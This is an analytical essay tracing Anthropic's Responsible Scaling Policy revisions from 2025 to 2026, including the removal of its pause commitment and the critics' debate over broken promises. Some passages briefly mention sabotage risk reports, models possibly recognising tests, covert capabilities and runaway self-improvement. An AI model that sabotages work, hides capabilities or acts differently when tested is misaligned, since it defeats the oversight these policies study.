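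Greenblatt's best argument was about how long ASL-3 security would have to last. Anthropic did not require ASL-4 security for AI research until a model could cause, or was on course to cause, two years' worth of progress in one. The company estimated normal growth in effective compute at about 35-fold a year, so the threshold was roughly 35 × 35, or about 1,000-fold. ASL-3 would therefore have to protect every model between an artificial junior researcher and one that doubled the pace of the whole field. Anthropic's explanation covered only the lower end of that range. Greenblatt had some sympathy for the company's reasoning on weapons and did not think weaker security for the current model was a very big deal.

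That model was Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's first under ASL-3, which it released on 22 May, eight days after changing the footnote. The next day, Greenblatt objected that "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute" was not how safety policies should work. He suspected that Anthropic's defenses had met the new standard but not the old one, which could mean that the company had briefly broken its own policy. He also listed innocent explanations, such as temporary measures that had met the old standard but were too expensive to maintain.

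The timing strongly suggests that Anthropic changed the footnote with Opus 4 in mind. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes preparing for ASL-3 after the company's previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, so Anthropic had time to learn which requirements would be difficult. But this does not show that Anthropic broke the old rule, and outsiders could not check whether it had.

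The word "quietly" was unfair, because Anthropic had announced the change on its website, explained its reasons in the changelog and posted a redline. Greenblatt himself praised the company for publishing its updates. He had better grounds for disputing Anthropic's description of the revision as "minor". Whether it was minor depended on how many employees could request access to the relevant systems. Anthropic referred to a "relatively small number" who might be capable of theft, but did not give a figure or explain what counted as a system that processes weights.

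The footnote caused another dispute that autumn. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued that Anthropic was probably violating its policy because it stored weights with outside computing companies, where they were unlikely to be safe from corporate spies. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, said he had shared roughly the same report with Anthropic one to two months earlier. He inferred from the company's responses that it counted the computing companies' employees as "insiders" and their executives as "sophisticated insiders", both of whom the standard excluded. He considered this an extreme stretch of the word "insider". If he understood Anthropic correctly, the footnote excluded far more people than most readers would have guessed from its reference to "internal employees".

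### The promise to define ASL-4

On the day Anthropic released Opus 4, the journalist Garrison Lovely accused the company of abandoning an older promise. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic had committed to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". Lovely (2025) reported in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that the company had reached ASL-3 without publicly defining ASL-4.

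An Anthropic spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 rewrite, which had changed how the levels worked. The spokesperson also denied that Anthropic could change its commitments at any time. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had to propose each change, and the board had to approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside Anthropic's management. Lovely replied that the Trust was behind schedule. According to TIME, it was supposed to have appointed three of five directors by November 2024, but Anthropic's website still listed only four directors in total.

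After publication, Anthropic told Lovely that the current policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4, and he updated the article. He maintained that the 2023 promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", the tests meant to show that a model was approaching ASL-4.

One writer on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum repeated the charge and urged people not to work on AI capabilities at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher posting in a personal capacity, called the charge false. He wrote that the policy clearly specified two ASL-4 thresholds, CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4, and that Anthropic had tested Opus 4 for both before release. The forum writer withdrew the charge and apologized.

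That apology conceded more than was necessary. Hubinger was right that thresholds existed. CBRN-4 describes a model that could substantially help the weapons program of a moderately resourced state, and Anthropic included expert testing for ASL-4 biological risks in its system card for Opus 4. But AI R&D-4, despite its number, required only ASL-3 security and a written case that Anthropic had dealt with the risks of misaligned models. Among the AI research thresholds, it was AI R&D-5 that required ASL-4 security. Hubinger's reply also did not address whether Anthropic had dropped its earlier promise.

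Anthropic confirmed in the changelog for version 2.1 that it had "decided not to maintain a commitment" to define tests for the next level in advance. It called the old approach needlessly complex because dangerous capabilities do not emerge in neat groups. This is a reasonable feasibility argument, since a model may be close to a dangerous level in biology and nowhere near one in AI research. In place of the commitment, Anthropic promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

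The spokesperson's account was therefore incomplete. The October 2024 rewrite had weakened the promise by moving the deadline from before training to before deployment, a change missing from that version's changelog. But Anthropic still promised to add ASL-4 thresholds to the policy, and it did not abandon the general commitment until March 2025, less than two months before releasing Opus 4. It kept the narrower October promise by publishing new thresholds in version 2.1 and testing Opus 4 against them before release.

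It is harder to say how far Anthropic departed from the 2023 promise. The detailed version of that promise covered capabilities and warning-sign tests, so critics who complained that ASL-4 safeguards were still undefined were asking for more than it clearly required. Anthropic had defined the capabilities and had at least some tests by the time it released the model. It is not clear from the published documents whether those tests existed before training reached the ASL-3 warning signs, as the promise required.

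One commenter asked whether Anthropic had technically kept its word because it was using ASL-3 only as a precaution and had not determined that Opus 4 needed it. This defense is weak because the 2023 deadline depended on warning signs that Anthropic had designed to appear before a model became dangerous.

Anthropic had disclosed the change in the changelog at the end of the policy, where most people would not look. The summary of version 2.1 on its updates page mentioned the new commitment to reconsider thresholds but not the one it replaced. A narrower form of Lovely's objection on principle still holds, because Anthropic gave up a promise and left that out of its most visible summary. He considered the change small compared with other companies' lapses, but he objected that a commitment is worth little if the company can withdraw it. The approval process only partly answers this objection,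 because the Trust had a right to be consulted but no veto.

### Anthropic's response

Anthropic did not restore the insider protections or the ASL-4 promise. It left version 2.2 unchanged from 14 May 2025 until it replaced the whole policy on 24 February 2026. Its replies to critics led them to make more corrections than the company did. Stein-Perlman and the forum writer retracted accusations, and Lovely revised his article.

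Anthropic may have believed its changes were right. The critics had also given it little reason to fear the consequences, since Greenblatt and Lovely both described the immediate harm as limited. Greenblatt added that he had never published some of his concerns about AI companies because this sort of criticism took so much time. Other revisions may have escaped complaint because nobody had time to examine them.

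Anthropic did make one change that Greenblatt had asked for, which was to assess risk more publicly. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, and it published the report for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. But the company said its reason was that it was finding it hard to rule out the AI R&D-4 threshold with confidence, and it did not mention outside criticism.

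## Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy and the amendments that followed

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a rewritten version 3.0. The company dropped its promise to pause when safeguards were not ready, and it turned its most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. It also committed to publishing much more about the risks of its models. By July it had amended the new policy four times, crediting outside readers for one amendment.

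### What Anthropic removed

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or deployment of a model without the safeguards its abilities call for | Delays only if Anthropic is clearly ahead, or if all its close rivals can show that their models are safe |
| Safety levels | Detailed ASL-3; ASL-4 for more dangerous models, mostly undefined | ASL-3 protections stay; no ASL-4 |
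| Theft by governments | Protection required at the highest AI research threshold | Protection recommended for the industry |
| AI research thresholds | Replacing an entry-level researcher; doubling the pace of progress | Doubling the pace of progress |
| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Chemical and biological |
| Reporting | Summaries of tests and safeguards with each deployed model | A Risk Report every three to six months |
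| Safety goals | Occasional updates on plans | A public Frontier Safety Roadmap |
| Better safeguards at a rival | No commitment | An effort to match them if the cost is similar |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) explained what a pause would involve. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, Anthropic could use temporary measures that were just as strong. Failing that, it would withdraw the model from use or, if it could not protect the weights, delete them. It would also monitor new models as it trained them and stop if one became as capable as the model it could not yet secure. Anthropic thought it would rarely have to go that far, but promised to prepare procedures for pausing training and to run exercises to test them.

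Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) contains no such rules and no promise to rehearse a pause. Anthropic did promise to maintain its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals did. But Williams and Freund point out that it is unclear whether the company would pause even if it broke this smaller set of promises.

The old pause commitment mattered most for models that Anthropic had not yet built. At its highest thresholds for AI research and weapons, Anthropic required or expected to require ASL-4 safeguards, including security strong enough to stop theft by governments. It had never defined ASL-4 in detail, but it had promised to specify the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it. Until it did, it could not train or deploy such a model without breaking its policy or invoking the escape clause.

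In version 3.0, Anthropic uses ASLs only to describe protections it already has. For more capable models, it recommends that every developer give a "strong argument" that the model will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely. At the AI research threshold, the argument has to cover users and thieves with the backing of leading states. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security at about SL4, the fourth of five levels defined by the research organization RAND.

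But Anthropic said it could not commit to following these recommendations alone. Its own plans for the AI research threshold are more modest:

- ambitious research projects on security
- complete records of its AI development, which AI systems would search for signs of trouble
- systematic tests of its models' alignment
- better attempts to break its own safeguards
- Risk Reports that at least one outside party reviews

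Anthropic also dropped nuclear and radiological weapons from the policy, along with a commitment to keep assessing whether its models could carry out sophisticated cyberattacks. It did not explain either removal. Williams and Freund suggest that the company may have come to think these risks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The removal of cyberattacks looks worse in hindsight, because six months later OpenAI declared Astra its first Critical model because of its cybersecurity capabilities. Anthropic had still not added a threshold for cyberattacks by version 3.4.

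### The threshold for AI research

Anthropic replaced version 2.2's two AI research thresholds with one. The new threshold keeps the substance of AI R&D-5, worded as compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. Anthropic dropped AI R&D-4, along with its requirement for a written case on misaligned models.

Anthropic removed AI R&D-4 at a convenient time. Two weeks earlier, it had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach that threshold, but ruling this out was becoming harder, and the company could soon have had to produce the written case that the threshold required. Its voluntary sabotage report on Opus 4.6 covered similar material, and version 3.0 added a threshold for models with enough access and ability to sabotage important work. For models that reach the new threshold, however, Anthropic promises only to describe the risk. It expects to be able to show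 that its models will not commit serious sabotage, but does not guarantee that it can.

The burden of proof also changed. Under version 2.2, if Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it, which triggered stronger safeguards. Under version 3.0, the AI research threshold applies only once Anthropic determines that a model could double the pace of progress, so uncertainty can delay stronger safeguards.

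### How Anthropic reversed the default

The escape clause in version 2.2 applied if a less careful developer posed a serious risk to the world. In that case, Anthropic wrote, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards." If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

As Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and could loosen them if its rivals did not have similar ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if its rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. An appendix to Anthropic's new policy describes three situations:

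- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has, or will soon have, a model past the AI research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **Its competitors are all careful.** There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for its safety. Anthropic will do at least as much to reduce risk as they do, and will delay its own models if necessary.
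- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt it at a similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

Both versions let Anthropic take its rivals into account, but they give opposite results when nobody knows what the rivals are doing. Suppose three companies are close behind Anthropic. Two have published convincing arguments that their models are safe, and the third has published nothing. Under version 2.2, Anthropic's requirements would have stayed in force unless it judged that the third company posed a serious risk and invoked the clause. Under version 3.0, Anthropic would be released from its promise to delay simply because the third company had published nothing. This could happen often, because Anthropic expects that in many cases it will lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

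### Risk Reports and the Roadmap

Anthropic's main substitute for the pause commitment is disclosure. Its Risk Reports cover all its public models and any internal model that could pose significantly greater risks. In each report, the company must assess the risk that remains after safeguards, explain whether the benefits justify that risk, and discuss whether it meets its own recommendations for the industry. If it goes ahead partly because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, it must also compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to encourage regulation.

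If this argument from marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. This improves oversight, since the Trust would only have had a right to be consulted if Anthropic had changed its policy to lower its safeguards under the old escape clause.

Version 3.0 did much less to guarantee outside review. Anthropic had to arrange a review only if a report covered a model past the AI research threshold and the public version left out so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. The company said it would work toward wider review, but that no well-established organizations existed to do it. The selection rules were fairly strict. Reviewers could have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal relationships with anyone there. They would be free to publish criticism as long as they kept the company's confidential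 information secret.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows the new approach in practice. The company builds its case about misaligned models from eight numbered claims, one of which is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also lists ways the case could be wrong. For example, its models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes. The numbered claims are more useful to critics than a bare statement that a model is below a threshold, because critics can dispute each one separately.

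The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that Anthropic does not treat as binding. The company promises to try not to make them less ambitious merely because it cannot meet them. The goals it has completed so far vary a lot in difficulty. One, completed by April 2026, was to launch "moonshot" research projects on security. Anthropic met it by choosing two projects and starting work on them.

A more demanding goal concerned Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find ways around its safeguards. The company set out to develop an internal method that could find as many weaknesses in its chemical and biological safeguards as all the bounty participants combined, and had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with the results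 of bounties held between April and September. Anthropic assessed the result itself, but the goal was specific enough that the company could have missed it.

### Anthropic's reasons

Most of Anthropic's reasons for the rewrite were about feasibility. The main one was a collective action problem. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

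Anthropic also said in its announcement that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. It had hoped that crossing one would produce evidence that could persuade governments and other companies to act. But once its models could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, it could no longer argue that the risk was low, and the tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such studies end.

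This explains why the thresholds persuaded no one else, but it is not a strong reason to drop the safeguards attached to them. When Anthropic could not rule out the biological risk in 2025, it adopted ASL-3 as a precaution and said in the same announcement that the cost had been reasonable.

Anthropic expected higher levels to be harder to manage and said they might be impossible for one company to reach. It quoted RAND's view that SL5, the highest level of security, was "currently not possible." But Anthropic recommended only about SL4 security for its AI research threshold, and RAND's remark does not show that SL4 is out of reach, although a single company might still take too long to get there. Anthropic could also have avoided the problem by defining ASL-4 loosely enough to meet it easily. To its credit, it rejected this option as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

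Williams and Freund report another justification, which concerns honesty. Under the old policy, if Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause. The company therefore had an incentive not to declare it, which could have misled outsiders about the risk. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also thought sufficient regulation was unlikely, so Anthropic could not count on governments to hold its rivals to the same standard.

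Later events give the argument about honesty some support. In November 2026, Anthropic declared in its share prospectus that its AI research threshold had been met. Under version 2.2, a similar finding would have required at least security against theft by governments. The new policy made the finding easier for Anthropic to admit, but largely because it required much less in response. Anthropic also had other reasons to be candid, since it was selling shares.

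These arguments did not address the accusation that Anthropic had broken a promise, and people debated it mainly on the forums.

### GovAI's assessment

Williams and Freund describe their first reaction to the rewrite as "rather negative." Their main concern was the loss of the pause commitment, which had made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to Anthropic's reputation. They also thought that a pause would have been a credible warning and might have moved others to address the collective action problem. They did not expect the same reaction if Anthropic released a model after calling its risk unacceptable in a Risk Report.

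They became more positive after studying the policy more closely. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause and knew about the escape clause, so they thought the company had given up less than it seemed. They liked the Roadmap because it gave concrete goals where the old policy had left ASL-4 undefined. They valued the Risk Reports for covering internal models and explaining Anthropic's decisions, which no other leading AI company did in a structured way. They also stressed that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place.

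They think Anthropic had three options. It could pause and fall behind, keep the pause commitment but use the escape clause when the time came, or drop the commitment and explain why. They prefer the last, partly because using the escape clause would have tempted the company to understate its marginal risk.

I don't think this argument is as strong as it looks, because the same temptation exists under version 3.0. Anthropic can still justify releasing a dangerous model by pointing to its rivals' models. It now has to publish its reasoning, and it needs the Trust's approval if that justification is important to the decision. But it could have added both requirements to the old escape clause and kept the pause commitment.

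Williams and Freund stood by their criticisms. They wanted Anthropic to make more promises that did not depend on its rivals, such as minimum staffing or investment for its Roadmap goals, or board approval before it deployed models above a certain capability level. They worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments but not the reports. They also objected that Anthropic still set its own goals, judged its own progress and chose what to redact. They concluded that whether the rewrite did more good than harm would depend on how Anthropic carried it out and how other companies reacted.

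They also argued that if collective action was the problem, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation. In November 2026, Amodei published proposed principles for AI legislation. The publication is weak evidence that their criticism had an effect, because Anthropic had already included concrete policy proposals among its Roadmap goals in February.

### Version 3.1 and the readers who found it unclear

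Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect on 2 April, less than six weeks after the rewrite. Anthropic did not name the readers who prompted its two clarifications.

One concerned the definition of the AI research threshold. "Compressing two years of progress into one" could mean that AI capabilities as a whole would improve twice as fast, or that researchers would become twice as productive. Anthropic said it meant the first. The two differ because researchers' work is only one driver of progress, so doubling their productivity might speed up progress by much less than a factor of two.

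Anthropic had therefore chosen the interpretation that made the threshold harder for a model to meet. Readers got a clear answer, but anyone who had assumed the other interpretation learned that the threshold would apply later than they had thought.

Anthropic also clarified that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, even if the policy did not require it. It added that this had already been true under version 3.0.

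Anthropic said on its website that neither update significantly changed the substance of the policy. In the changelog, which *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) reproduces, the company also describes the revisions as mostly clarifications, but admits that the new threshold involved "some substantive changes" to better reflect its intent.

The changelog also lists a third revision, missing from the website, to how Anthropic uses internal feedback on Risk Reports. In Version 3.0, Anthropic had promised comments from "separate internal reviewers." The text in force since July calls for comprehensive internal feedback but does not require the reviewers to be separate from the people who wrote the report. The change is small, but forum writers had complained about this kind of omission in 2024 and 2025.

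Anthropic responded to the readers quickly, but it took on no new obligations.

### Version 3.2 and the Trust's new powers

On 29 April, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust more control over outside review. The Trust can now require a review of all or part of any Risk Report, even if the report doesn't meet the two conditions in version 3.0. Anthropic also needs the Trust's approval of the reviewers, where previously it only had to consult the Trust. The company promised to brief the Trust regularly on its training plans, tests and safeguards.

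These changes partly address a criticism that Williams and Freund had published by mid-March. They complained that only narrow conditions would trigger an independent review, and that in the meantime Anthropic would be "grading its own homework." They suggested that Anthropic commit to working with outside organizations that could become reviewers, but did not ask for the Trust to have new powers.

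Anthropic credited no one for the amendment and gave no reason for it in the changelog or on its website. It had said in February that it was already running trial reviews and wanted to expand them, so it may have planned something similar before the criticism appeared. The amendment's subject and timing fit the criticism, but its remedy was different, so I would treat this as at most a possible case of influence.

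The amendment made more difference than the clarifications in version 3.1 because it gave the Trust, a body outside management, a new power. But a review happens only if the Trust asks for one, and it can be private, so the public may never learn what the reviewers found.

### Versions 3.3 and 3.4

Anthropic revised its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons in version 3.3, on 26 May. The old threshold covered models that could significantly help a capable team make weapons far more destructive than the COVID-19 pandemic. The new one covers models that could replace a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only a few hundred, for a team with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs. The weapon now only has to be capable of harm comparable to that of COVID-19.

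The revision therefore made the threshold stricter in one way and looser in another. A model that greatly speeds up an expert team's work but cannot replace the specialist might have met the old threshold and might not meet the new one. Anthropic said only that the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern."

In version 3.4, on 8 July, Anthropic returned to the AI research threshold. A model can now reach it in either of two ways:

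- Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.
- Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, and AI's contribution to research is a plausible reason for much of it. The comparison is with the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed significantly, and with the pace Anthropic would expect without that contribution.

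Anthropic also settled a question raised in discussion about what would happen if other sources of progress dried up, for example because computing power grew more slowly, and AI systems doing research made up the difference. It decided that this would not count as a doubling, because the trend might continue without accelerating, even though progress would be much faster than it would have been without AI. This is a reasonable way to identify runaway self-improvement, which is the threshold's purpose, but it means that AI could be responsible for most of the field's progress without meeting the second condition.

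Anthropic had now revised this threshold twice in under five months, and it conceded that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize." It is hard for outsiders to hold the company to a threshold it keeps redefining, even if each new definition is better than the last. Despite the revisions, Anthropic still declared in November that the threshold was met.

Version 3.4 also loosened Anthropic's promise to share unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who had regular clearance. The company now had to share them with at least 200 employees, and the rest of the cleared staff would get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic explained that some information was too sensitive to circulate widely in a growing company. The change weakens an internal check, because Anthropic had been relying on employees who read the full report to object if the public version was misleading. The company also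 promised to disclose every redaction in the public version, which should help outside readers a little.

Another change allowed a Risk Report to describe Anthropic's models as they were up to 30 days before publication. The company said it wanted to avoid rushed analysis of recent developments. Five weeks after the change, on 14 August, it published a report covering the period up to 15 July, exactly 30 days earlier. As with the footnote on insiders in 2025, Anthropic relaxed a rule shortly before it needed the leeway. This time the harm to safety was probably small, since a more careful report may well justify a month's delay.

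### Whether the pause commitment returned

Anthropic did not restore the pause commitment in any of the four amendments. It came closest in version 3.1, which clarified the policy's passage on pausing. In the current wording, Anthropic says that it "would strongly consider pausing" development or deployment to make its models safer, even where its commitments about competitors do not require a delay. The company could therefore consider a pause, decide against it and still be following its policy.

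Anthropic changed its conduct before it changed its written policy. On 30 November 2026, Eadicicco reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. When Anthropic updated its policy page two days later, version 3.4 was still the current text. Under that policy, Anthropic could end the pause whenever it chose, unless one of the commitments about competitors applied.

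## Broken promise or unworkable promise: the two kinds of argument about Anthropic's rewrite

When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, critics mostly complained that the company had broken a promise, and defenders mostly answered that it could not sensibly have kept that promise. On the day of the rewrite, Karnofsky (2026) defended it at length in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong post giving his own views and not the company's. Oliver Habryka and others replied in the comments. Five weeks later, Mowshowitz (2026) collected the arguments from LessWrong and X in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* and mostly sided with the critics.

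Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023 and wrote the Carnegie Endowment's primer on if-then commitments. But he did not work at Anthropic when it made its original promises, and he began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, a month after joining full-time.

The critics' main objection of principle runs roughly as follows:

1. Anthropic led people to believe that it would pause if its safeguards were not ready.
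2. People acted on that belief, and Anthropic benefited.
3. Anyone who invites others to rely on a promise owes them something for withdrawing it, even with good reason.
4. Anthropic withdrew the promise, so it owes something to the people who relied on it.

Critics made two more arguments, one about whether a company can commit itself to something it is free to cancel and the other about the effect on trust in its later promises.

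### What Anthropic's employees had said

Habryka wrote under Karnofsky's post that Anthropic employees had told him "on more than a dozen occasions" that the policy bound the company, as Odysseus had himself bound to the mast to resist the Sirens. He had been asking them about Anthropic's earlier apparent promise not to advance the state of AI capabilities. Many employees denied that Anthropic had broken any such promise, but told him that the scaling policy was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it.

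Outsiders cannot check private conversations, but Habryka also cited a public one from 2023. A critic had complained that Anthropic's policy did not make clear when the company "would actually pause". Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic evidently hadn't read the policy, and said he was disappointed by such "exceedingly lazy takes". Hubinger had helped draft the policy, as he disclosed in his post about such policies, *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023).

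In 2026, Hubinger answered that Habryka had misread him. He said he had been correcting a critic who claimed that the policy did not state the conditions for a pause, and had not said that Anthropic would never change those conditions. Habryka replied with an analogy. Suppose a LessWrong user worries that the site will pass private messages to outsiders, and Habryka points to a privacy policy that forbids it. If he amended the policy a week later and sent the messages, he could hardly defend himself by saying that he had only described the policy as it stood.

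The analogy exaggerates the speed of the change, since Anthropic waited more than two years and announced the change. But Habryka is right on the main point. Someone who asks when a company would pause wants to know what the company will do, and Hubinger's answer was bound to reassure readers about that. Hubinger was probably sincere. According to Mowshowitz, he predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would force Anthropic to pause, and Habryka set up a prediction market on the question. By April 2026, the market put the chance at about zero.

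Better evidence comes from Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom Mowshowitz quotes at length. Thomas thought the exchange with Hubinger was a bad example but accepted the general charge. He said much of the policy's first version, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, had presented "a much more ironclad view" of the commitments than Anthropic now takes. He called this "pretty poor judgement" and included himself among those at fault. Karnofsky also wrote that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

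Anthropic's current policy also supports the critics. In version 3.4, Anthropic says it had previously committed to making its own models acceptably safe "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". That description overlooks the old escape clause, but if Anthropic now describes the promise as unconditional, readers in 2023 could reasonably have understood it that way too.

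### Who relied on the promise

A LessWrong commenter called aysja wrote that many people had relied on the pause commitment, including by "making career decisions on the basis of" it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, said that Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and argue for voluntary measures when governments might have considered stricter laws. He also suspected that the commitments had helped attract investors, but could not confirm it.

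In the reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, Thomas agreed that the policy had played some part in recruitment, though he thought the talk of not pushing the frontier had mattered more. He disputed the charge about regulation, saying the intention had been to show that if-then commitments worked so that lawmakers could adopt them. He would not discuss fundraising.

Habryka thought the promise had also misled people who never worked for Anthropic. He recalled warning people that China would steal the weights of any very powerful American model, and being told that Anthropic had committed to preventing such theft, so the theft must be preventable. Another commenter had discussed the highest levels of security with many funders and policy researchers, and had never heard any of them mention Anthropic's policy. The promise may therefore have influenced fewer people than Habryka believed.

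Habryka's broadest claim was that about 60 percent of the talent and funding in AI safety had gone into plans built around conditional commitments, including developing the tests that would trigger them. Karnofsky replied that the work on tests had begun earlier and was useful for other reasons. Habryka had also said that most of Anthropic's safety work in 2024 and 2025 was organized around the policy, but after Karnofsky objected, he said the policy was responsible for 15 to 20 percent of that work. Such a large correction within one conversation suggests that nobody has a reliable figure.

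Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in the claims that people had relied on the promise, but he was surprised by how few "tangible specifics" he had seen about who promised what and who made important decisions as a result. Asking for such details is reasonable for someone trying to work out what Anthropic owes and to whom. Their absence is a weaker defense of the company, which can find out more easily than its critics what its recruiters told candidates. People who took a job because of the promise may also be reluctant to say publicly that they regret it.

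The argument that people relied on the promise is strongest for the last year of the old policy. Ó hÉigeartaigh asked when Anthropic had decided that its commitments were not firm. Thomas said there had been no single moment, but staff had wide access to early discussions of something like version 3.0 in January 2025. Anthropic published two more versions of the old policy that spring with the pause commitment still in place. Someone deciding in the summer of 2025 whether to work there could have relied on a promise that people inside were already trying to remove. Mowshowitz learned that the board had approved the change only "very recently", so Anthropic was not hiding a final decision, but it could have told the public that the commitment was under review.

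### Whether Anthropic had committed itself at all

Habryka also argued that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. Karnofsky replied that "we can revise anytime" was a poor description of a revision that had taken him a year of hard work. He wanted future revisions to be somewhat easier, but not effortless.

Both have a point. A tenant who can break a lease by paying three months' rent has still signed a real lease, because the penalty makes leaving expensive. The penalty Anthropic faced was mostly embarrassment. That is why Mowshowitz objected when Karnofsky counted people's rigid view of the policy among its problems. If people had not been prepared to get angry about a broken commitment, nothing would have enforced it.

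Both of the critics' arguments find fault with Anthropic, though they may seem to conflict. If Anthropic was never committed, it had no commitment to break in 2026, but it had let its employees describe something as binding that was not. The fault would then lie in what they said in 2023. Robert Long, a philosopher, thought the dispute with Hubinger was largely about the meaning of "commitment". He agreed that anyone who had used the word should either have fought the change or now be saying "we decided to break our commitment".

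The same argument started again over the new policy. When Thomas wrote that Anthropic was now "committed" to reporting on the risks of certain internal models, Habryka objected to the word and suggested "intending". Thomas offered "committed to under this policy", which Mowshowitz also rejected. The wording matters because a reader deciding whether to rely on a company needs to know whether it is making a promise or describing a plan.

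### The cost to later promises

The argument about trust can be made without identifying anyone whom Anthropic wronged, because people judge promises partly by how earlier ones turned out. Companies and governments may someday need to agree on limits to AI development, and such an agreement would only work if each side believed the others would comply even when it was expensive. Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic had made that trust harder to establish, for itself and for others.

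Ruben Bloom, who works on LessWrong, described how he gradually lost trust in Anthropic. In 2022, its employees justified their work to him by saying the company was committed to not pushing the frontier. After Anthropic abandoned that position, the scaling policy became the reason to trust it, and then that reason failed too. Habryka wrote that Anthropic had failed so often to set reasonable expectations that it was hard not to have an adversarial relationship with it, though he exempted Karnofsky, whom he had found clear and consistent.

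Karnofsky worried that this kind of reaction makes people afraid to admit mistakes. He wanted readers to judge a revision on its merits, without strongly presuming that loosening a commitment is bad. He has a point about incentives, since a company that makes no promises can't be accused of breaking them. One reader of Mowshowitz's essay complained that people were punishing Anthropic for breaking its safety promises more than they punished OpenAI, which in that reader's view had never taken safety seriously.

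But Karnofsky's proposal would remove most of the value of a promise. If a company may reconsider on the merits whenever it likes, outsiders learn from its promise only what it currently expects to think best. A promise is useful because the company has accepted an added penalty for changing its mind. The penalty needn't be so high that the company sticks to a bad policy, but there must be one. Williams and Freund think whether Anthropic can rebuild trust depends on whether it follows through on the new policy.

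### Why Karnofsky thought the promise was unworkable

Anthropic officially explained the rewrite by citing competition, the difficulty of the highest safeguards and the ambiguity of its thresholds. Karnofsky added detail from inside the company, and his critics answered each point.

He thought a pause by Anthropic alone would backfire. Some companies not far behind would see the pause as an opportunity, and it would probably help them recruit and raise money. To everyone else, Anthropic would look "deluded and over-alarmist". He also argued that the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose a draw, so Anthropic would lose influence by falling behind. He did not rule out pausing one day, and had written a private document about the circumstances that might call for it. But he did not think he could turn those circumstances into a reliable rule, because so much would depend on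 politics and on who found the evidence convincing.

One commenter compared the pause commitment to nuclear deterrence. A country gains nothing by retaliating after a first strike, but its promise to retaliate may prevent the strike. Similarly, a pause might look pointless once every company is racing, but a believable promise to pause could have discouraged the race earlier. The commenter was right that a credible promise might have worked even though one that few people fully believed did not. But nuclear retaliation hurts the attacker, while a pause by Anthropic would have helped its rivals. Anthropic could have influenced them by setting an example or raising an alarm, but neither would have threatened them much.

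Karnofsky's argument about security was stronger. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years their models would reach thresholds generally understood to require protection against state-backed thieves. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have that protection ready in time except by pausing, perhaps for years, or by restricting the models so tightly that it would have a similar effect.

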